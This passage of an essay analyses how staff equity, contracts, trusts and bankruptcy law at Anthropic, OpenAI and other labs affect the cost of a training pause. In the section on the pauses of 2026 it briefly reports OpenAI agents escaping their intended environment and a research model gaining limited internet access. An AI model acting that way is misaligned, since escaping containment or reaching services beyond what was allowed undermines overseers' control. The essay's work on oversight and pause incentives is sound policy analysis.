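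The contracts for later years are much larger. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and reports that Anthropic must pay 70% of it, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of Anthropic's customers, however, pay according to use and can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the $16.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter.

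If the $441 billion falls due evenly over five years and Anthropic can cancel the rest, it would owe roughly $88 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue comes to less than that, about $67 billion over a full year. In a full stop, Anthropic would also stop selling the models it already has.

| First year of a pause | Revenue | Computing bills | Salaries and top-up | Shortfall | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
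| Training-only, sales hold steady | $67 billion | $88 billion | $5.4 billion | $26 billion | 11% |
| Training-only, sales halve | $34 billion | $88 billion | $5.4 billion | $60 billion | 24% |
| Full stop | None | $88 billion | $5.4 billion | $94 billion | 38% |

The table leaves out other running costs, and the bills are probably lower in the early years, while new data centres are still opening. On these assumptions Anthropic could survive a full stop of about two and a half years. Staff pay would be 6% of what it owed in the first year, so cutting the pay it had promised would barely help it survive longer.

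The middle row may be more realistic than the top one for a long pause by Anthropic alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones and expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The closest evidence about sales comes from June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's two most capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company had to withdraw both worldwide. Revenue still rose 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Fable later returned to sale, so the episode is weak evidence about a year-long pause.

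A paused lab could also raise money by selling computing capacity it could not use, if its contracts allowed resale. If Anthropic paused alone, rivals would probably buy it, but that would speed up the competitors Anthropic worried about. In an industry-wide pause, few companies would want the capacity.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers might also agree to wait for their money. Google and Microsoft sell it computing and bought shares in the private sale, so they would lose on those shares if they forced the company into bankruptcy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues instead that, because of these ties, a pause could become a contract dispute with the company's largest financial partners. Both could be true for pauses of different lengths, since a supplier might accept a delay of three months but not three years.

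### A pause at OpenAI

OpenAI has much less room to keep paying staff during a pause. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion to $105 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Together, these figures imply spending of about $145 billion in 2027.

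If a training-only pause held revenue at $35 billion and OpenAI couldn't cut its spending, it would use up $110 billion in 2027, more than the cash it is known to have. In a full stop, $100 billion would last about eight months. If OpenAI could halve its spending, the training-only pause would use up only $37.5 billion, slightly less than it already expects to use. Its ability to pay therefore depends far more on how much spending it can cancel than on the $3.84 billion top-up.

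OpenAI projected in July that it would spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030 (Stan 2026: *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Partners finance much of that building, so they would bear some of the loss in a pause, but they might then stop lending. OpenAI would also struggle to raise money elsewhere. Dina reports that the company has given investors more time to complete its $20 billion funding round and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. If OpenAI wants staff to believe it would make a pause payment, it would do well to set the money aside beforehand.

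### Who can change the promise

Companies usually grant shares under a plan that the board can amend or end. Most plans forbid amendments that materially harm shares already granted unless the holder consents. A lab could announce a general policy of continuing to vest shares through a pause, then withdraw it before pausing. But if it wrote that promise into each employee's share agreement, it would normally need the employee's consent to remove it.

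A general policy gives staff little protection, as a California case shows. The telephone company Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if their jobs disappeared, as long as nothing materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. In 2000, the state's Supreme Court ruled that an employer may end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't interfere with vested benefits. A lab could avoid this weakness by giving its promise a fixed term or by agreeing not to withdraw it without two years' notice.

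The detailed terms of a share plan can also undermine a clear promise. Plans often give the directors who run them the final say on what the terms mean, which would let them decide whether a halt counts as a pause. The contract should take that decision away from them. Employers can dismiss most American employees at any time without cause, so a promise of continued vesting needs a matching payment for anyone the lab dismisses.

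A signed contract lets employees sue for unpaid money, but a lawsuit takes years and means fighting an employer they may still work for. A lab in trouble could offer everyone half the money now in exchange for dropping their claims, and many would accept. Clauses that make the lab cover employees' legal costs and pay interest on late payments would make this tactic less attractive.

### Setting money aside in a trust

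Companies that promise executives money years in advance often put it in a rabbi trust, named after a 1980 US tax ruling about a congregation's arrangement for its rabbi. The company can't take the money back for its own use while it still owes the executives, and they pay no income tax until they receive it. But the company's creditors can claim the money if the company becomes insolvent. A rabbi trust would therefore protect lab staff if the lab later decided not to pay or came under new management, but not if it went bankrupt.

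A secular trust puts the money out of creditors' reach, but employees usually owe income tax as soon as their right to the money becomes unconditional, which for a pension may be decades before they can spend it. This matters less for a pause payment, because the right would become unconditional only when the pause happened, at about the time employees received the money. It is harder to decide what happens to the money if there is never a pause. If the lab can take it back, creditors may try to claim that right. The trust could instead pay any leftover money to a charity, but the lab would then have spent the full amount even without a pause.

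A lab should fill the trust while its finances are healthy, because US tax law penalises plans that lock money away for staff when the employer's finances get worse. The trust should hold something safe, such as government bonds, since the lab's own shares would lose value just when staff needed the money.

A trust of $5.44 billion would cover salaries and the top-up for 4,000 people for a year. If the lab could earn five percentage points more on that money elsewhere, the trust would cost it $272 million a year. The same cover for 200 risk evaluators would need a trust of $272 million, which would cost about $14 million a year on the same assumption. A lab could also buy a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the lab doesn't, but the bank would probably demand collateral from a company without a credit rating.

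### What staff would get in a bankruptcy

Without a trust, staff of a bankrupt lab would share its remaining assets with its other creditors. US bankruptcy law puts unpaid wages ahead of most other debts, but only wages earned in the 180 days before the filing, up to $17,150 per person. That is about half a month's salary for the illustrative employee. The rest of the claim would rank with the lab's other unsecured debts. If those creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar, the employee would receive $192,000 of an unpaid $960,000 top-up.

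The law also caps damages for ending an employment contract at one year's pay, plus whatever pay was already due. Staff promised three years' paid leave who then lost their jobs could therefore claim only about one year's pay for that leave.

Promises linked to shares may be even less secure. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, former employees claimed the value of stock units they had received as part of their pay. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that these claims ranked behind those of ordinary creditors, alongside shareholders, who got nothing. A top-up that covers the fall in an employee's shares could meet the same objection. A fixed cash bonus would have a better chance of ranking as an ordinary debt, which gives staff a reason to prefer it even though it matches each person's loss less accurately.

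Money that staff have already received is safer, but a bankruptcy court can sometimes reverse payments made in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it for directors and senior executives. A lab that kept operating under court protection would still have to pay people for new work, so bankruptcy would not necessarily end salaries. The lab might also be able to get out of some of its computing contracts, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside the staff.

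### What directors may and must do

A shareholder might sue the board for paying people who were not working on new models. Courts in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, usually leave such decisions to directors who are properly informed, act in good faith and have no personal stake. Keeping staff through a pause is an ordinary business reason for the payments. The board's position is stronger if it made the promise before the pause, since the lab then owes the money. It is weaker if directors or founders would collect large payments, because a court would look more closely at whether the deal was fair.

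Both companies are public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose as well as a profit motive. Anthropic's prospectus describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the board of such a company could dismiss the chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected a huge loss of shareholder value, as long as it had weighed shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. Paying staff during a pause should be easier to defend than such a dismissal.

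The same law gives staff no way to demand payment. Directors must weigh employees' interests, among others, but only shareholders can sue over how they do so. At a listed company, the shareholders suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The illustrative employee's $1.2 million of vested shares would not be enough, although two such employees could sue together. Even then, the case would be about whether the board had weighed the interests properly, whereas a contract would let them sue for the money.

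OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025 that its directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. That makes it easier for the board to pause over investors' objections. It probably doesn't settle what the company owes its staff afterwards, which looks more like a question of pay than of safety.

If a pause brought a lab close to insolvency, directors would have to be careful about new pay promises. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can sue on its behalf, and a generous bonus the board approved in the last month would be an obvious target.

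### OpenAI's exit agreements

The May 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements shows how a lab can keep control over pay that staff think is already theirs. Staff held units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Under the company's founding documents, OpenAI could cancel even vested units if a departing employee did not sign, within 60 days, a release that included a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI also controlled who could sell in its tender offers, so it could leave a former employee with units that had no buyer.

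Vox's first report appeared on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents signed by senior executives, including Altman. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In June, after further complaints, it gave former employees the same access to tender offers as current staff.

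OpenAI did not break a promise to pay, and nobody is known to have lost vested units. But the threat of losing them was enough to make people sign, and a pause contract could easily contain the same terms that made the threat possible. Anyone offered a pause payment should check whether the lab can cancel it, require another signature before paying it, or decide when the employee may sell any equity.

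Publicity fixed the problem much faster than a lawsuit could have. OpenAI was growing and competing for researchers, so it had good reason to protect its reputation, and it lost almost nothing by dropping the threat. But a paused lab that owed staff $3.84 billion would save a lot of money by not paying. In an industry-wide pause, it would also worry less about losing people to rivals.

### Anthropic's pledge to finance a pause

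Anthropic once publicly pledged to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training or a long delay before release. The pledge was part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, which also committed the company to pause scaling whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's partners would keep access to existing models during such a pause, so the company was preparing to pause training while sales continued.

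The pledge did not mention staff pay, and no outsider could enforce it. But to keep it, a lab would need to hold cash and avoid large bills it couldn't cancel, and staff would need it to do the same before they could trust a pause payment. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the wider commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

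The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund called this version the policy's most significant update yet.

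Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic still makes some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. A company that takes this view has little reason to hold a reserve for its own pause, and computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars fit the newer position much better than they fit the 2023 pledge.

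The employee who led the rewrite defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. The employee accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it published the first version and $380 billion when it removed the commitment to pause. Competition between the labs also grew over those years, so this does not prove that money drove the change. But staff can take it as a warning that a promise may be hardest to keep once a company is valuable enough to make the promise expensive.

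Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026 without needing any employee's consent. To remove a pause payment from its employment contracts, it would need about 5,300 people to agree.

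## What labs have adopted so far

As of early December 2026, no AI lab appears to have adopted any of these pay designs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (part of SpaceX since February) have not announced cash pay for risk evaluators, guaranteed pay and vesting through a pause, pause bonuses or insurance against losses from a pause. The evidence that labs have not adopted them is stronger for some designs than for others.

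Cash-only pay for evaluators is the easiest design to check, because labs advertise their jobs. In the United States, all five companies have typically offered equity as well as a salary, including for safety roles. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its testing for dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Some evaluators may have privately negotiated all-cash contracts, but a lab with a rule against giving evaluators equity would be unlikely to offer it to the most senior one. Anthropic's choice of Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, also suggests that it has no such rule. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, and each co-founder now holds shares worth about $29 billion.

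A promise to keep paying staff through a pause might appear in a lab's safety framework, the published policy on when it would hold a model back. All five companies have frameworks that cover tests, safeguards and security, and Meta's provides for stopping development of a model whose most serious risks the company can't reduce. None is known to cover staff pay during a pause.

Such a promise could also sit in employment contracts or share agreements, which outsiders rarely see, so they can say only that there is no public record of pay guarantees or pause bonuses. Anthropic, as a listed company, has to disclose its top executives' pay, so a pause bonus for its leaders should appear in its filings, and no known press account of its prospectus mentions one. OpenAI will face the same requirement only when it lists. A secret scheme for ordinary staff is unlikely at either company, because the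 promise affects behaviour only if staff know about it, and thousands of people would then have to keep quiet.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving power to people with no financial stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested" experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust's class of stock carries no economic rights, so the trust would lose no money if the share price fell 40%. In a dispute over a pause, the trustees could replace directors who refused to pause or protect those who had paused.

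The trust's power has limits. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, including the election of the other directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust together with the employees. These people have the most to lose from a pause, since employees held $232 billion of equity when the company listed. A pay design that made employees indifferent to a pause would therefore strengthen the trust by removing one reason for them to side with the founders against trustees who wanted to pause.

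Before the listing, Anthropic considered making all staff sell their shares through preset trading plans. 董 gave three reasons, none related to pauses: avoiding insider-trading cases, spreading out sales that might otherwise depress the share price, and keeping the company's open internal culture. Amodei talks to staff at length twice a month and writes bluntly on the company's messaging system, so ordinary employees may know things that investors don't.

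Anthropic had made no known decision when Reuters relayed the story in July. MarketWatch and EconoTimes later described the share-sale terms in the listing documents, and neither mentioned compulsory plans. It remains unclear whether Anthropic adopted them.

Trading plans would not necessarily reduce anyone's loss from a pause. The illustrative employee could cut the loss from $960,000 to $240,000 by selling all the vested shares over a year, but a plan could also schedule very few sales. Plans usually set a price for each sale, so an employee who set a $100 minimum when the shares were at $120 would sell nothing after a pause cut the price to $72. US rules also make ordinary employees wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, so staff who saw a pause coming couldn't sell at once.

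The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering a lock-up longer than the usual period of about 180 days. The final terms let staff sell up to 10% of their locked-up securities from the first day but required them to hold other shares for longer. If the illustrative employee sold 10% of all holdings, or $240,000, the loss from a pause would fall only to $864,000.

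The remaining shares unlock in stages over about a year. By MarketWatch's figures, about 3.3 billion of the 15.5 billion shares under lock-up and similar agreements, or about a fifth, will have unlocked by just after the annual results. If Anthropic began a long pause the next day, holders of the other four-fifths could not sell as the price fell. A lock-up protects new investors from a sudden increase in shares for sale, but it also keeps staff exposed to losses from a pause.

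Staff have had earlier chances to sell. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was preparing to let some employees sell shares. Anyone who sold then no longer stands to lose money on those shares in a pause, but missed a more than fourfold rise in the company's value by December. Colleagues who saw that may be less willing to sell next time. Tender offers reduce exposure only for people who sell, and the most optimistic employees probably keep the most shares.

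In the October 2024 edition of its safety policy, Anthropic also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This helps prevent threats like those in OpenAI's exit agreements, but it doesn't protect employees from a fall in the value of their shares if a warning leads to a pause.

### OpenAI

The closest measures OpenAI has taken applied to its leaders. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in that arm at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, which would probably have included stopping training for safety reasons. OpenAI restructured in 2025, and it is unclear whether an equivalent rule survived.

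Altman received no shares in that restructuring. If he still has none, a pause would cost him little directly, although some of his other investments may depend on demand from AI companies. OpenAI has not presented this as a way to make pausing easier. The 2023 revolt also showed that removing only the leaders' stake is a weak safeguard, since directors without shares lost to staff who had them.

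OpenAI has made equity easier for ordinary staff to earn by abolishing its vesting cliff, and has occasionally offered them an alternative to equity. Employees who got its August 2025 retention bonuses could reportedly take them in cash, shares or a mixture. The cash option was a small, one-off version of cash pay, which keeps its value in a pause. But the offer had no condition about safety work, and an employee who expected the company to grow would have chosen shares.

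OpenAI delayed a stock market listing partly for safety, but the delay may have given its employees a larger financial stake in avoiding a pause. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman put off the listing because the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better in private. Staying private could make a pause easier to order, because the company faces less pressure from public shareholders. But employees must wait for the next tender offer to sell their shares, and a pause might delay that too.

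### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no known pause pay scheme either, but their staff have less need of one. DeepMind employees usually get shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta employees get shares in Meta. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising. If AI models accounted for a tenth of such a company's value and a pause cut that tenth by 40%, the share price would fall by 4%, and someone with $2.4 million of shares would lose $96,000. Staff can also sell vested shares on the stock market, within the company's trading rules, and put the money elsewhere.

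Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind wasn't designed to make staff indifferent to a pause, but it reduces their financial loss from one more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done on purpose. It also gives researchers less chance of getting rich from AI, which may help explain why so many leave DeepMind for Anthropic and OpenAI.

xAI's staff are somewhere in between. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so an AI pause would threaten only part of its value. But the company listed only in June, and Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* put the shares still due for release by mid-2027 at 12.9 billion. Staff whose shares are among them cannot yet sell.

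DeepMind comes closest to paying people who aren't working, through its paid non-competes, but these cover only researchers who leave, not staff whose work stops because of a pause.

The effects on the illustrative employee, who would normally lose $960,000, vary widely.

| Measure | Status | Pause loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees with no financial stake (Anthropic) | In place | $960,000, since it doesn't cover staff |
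| First-day sale of 10% of holdings (Anthropic) | In place | $864,000 |
| Preset plan that sells all vested shares over a year (Anthropic) | Considered, outcome unclear | $240,000 after a year |
| Cash option on a one-off bonus (OpenAI) | Offered in 2025 | $960,000 on existing shares |
| Shares in a company with many other businesses (Google DeepMind, Meta) | Normal pay | About $96,000 |

### Outside evaluators

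Labs can also leave some judgements to outsiders. Amodei's November essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside labs with access like an employee's, according to the list of its principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept such evaluators even if its rivals don't. Another organisation would pay them, so they would have no share grant to lose. No lab has proposed anything closer to evaluators on cash pay. Whether they would be indifferent to a pause depends on their private investments.

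METR, a non-profit that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. That protects its income if it displeases a lab. It is unclear whether METR also restricts staff ownership of AI shares, a restriction that would matter most for any who used to work at a lab.

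Government evaluators have clearer rules. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff must follow the British civil service code. They must declare any shareholdings, including those of close family, that their official position could help them profit from, and follow any instruction to sell or manage them. The technology investor Ian Hogarth reportedly agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building the largest models when the government chose him in 2023 to chair the taskforce that became the institute. Both the code and that agreement deal with wealth evaluators already have, which a change in pay alone would not affect.

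U.S. federal employees generally commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own financial interests, but small holdings in listed companies, currently up to $15,000, are exempt. An evaluator at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore own $15,000 of Anthropic shares while testing its models. If the share price fell by 40%, the evaluator would lose $6,000, and the illustrative lab employee would lose 160 times as much.

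The European Union's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises its regulators to be independent of any AI provider. A lab could copy any of these rules for its own evaluators, and the British version, with its disclosure and power to order a sale, would need the least adaptation. But all of them apply to people whose employer has nothing to gain from a higher share price. A lab would be asking its evaluators to give up the main reward their colleagues receive.

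### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents escaped their intended environment. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Anthropic then slowed down, though no accident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had held back its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers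 that make up the trained system) from theft.

There are no known statements about pay, vesting or bonuses during any of these halts, most likely because the terms did not change. Staff kept their jobs and had plenty to do. OpenAI needed people to fix the containment problems. Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This resembles the "pause roles" suggested in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, but nobody has reported whether those researchers kept the same terms or how many welcomed the move.

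These halts were too short to be much of a test of a pay design. If the illustrative employee's vesting had stopped, the 12 days in September would have cost about $20,000 and Anthropic's six weeks about $69,000, compared with the $1.32 million at stake in a year-long pause. Rivals had little time to recruit anyone. OpenAI's staff could not have sold shares on most of those days anyway, and new investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion the month after its second pause ended. A lab can rely on staff goodwill for two weeks, but in a year-long pause staff would have to plan their mortgages, visas and careers around it.

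Anthropic's delay is still informative because it is the first by a listed lab. On 3 December, three days after Amodei's essay, the shares traded at $122.14, above their first-day high. Other news may have lifted them, and some investors may have known of the delay already, but there is no sign that the six-week delay cost staff anything. Had Anthropic promised all 5,300 employees a fixed $960,000 for any halt of 30 days or more, it might have owed them about $5.1 billion. A payment based on the fall in the share price would have been zero. The episode favours payments tied to the share price over fixed bonuses, at least for short halts.

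The episode also shows how much a payout depends on the contract's trigger. Amodei called the change a delay, although the LessWrong post called it a pause, so a contract that paid out when the company declared a pause would have paid nothing. A trigger based on computing use might not have paid out either, because a lab can postpone pretraining one model while using a lot of computing for later stages of training another. And if Anthropic had revised its training plan before filing it for the quarter, comparing planned and actual computing would have shown no gap.

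### Reasons for not adopting a design

No lab has publicly explained why it hasn't adopted one of these designs, and there is no record of a lab formally considering them. Carlsmith and another Anthropic employee gave personal reasons for accepting equity, but neither was speaking for the company.

The companies' stated views on pausing are a more convincing explanation. If Anthropic won't pace the frontier alone, as Mowshowitz concluded, it has little reason to negotiate terms for stopping. OpenAI's position is similar. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

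Cost probably matters too, but only for some designs. A 25% cash premium for 200 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, which either lab could easily afford. Covering the losses of all Anthropic's employees could cost $93 billion, and promising that much in advance might alarm investors who had just bought its shares. Cost explains why a lab would reject a company-wide guarantee, but not why it hasn't tried cash pay for a few dozen people who test models.

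Labs also use equity to hire and keep staff, so they have had good reason not to weaken it while rivals offered more. Some leaders may also privately value the financial stake that critics want to remove, since staff who would lose money in a pause have a reason to argue against one. That is speculation, and it fits poorly with the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI approved of hundreds of their employees signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

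Anthropic would find it hardest to argue that it needs no plan for pay during a pause. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Lifland quoted, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If he means it, the company has named a condition under which its employees could lose much of their wealth, but it has not publicly said what would happen to their pay.
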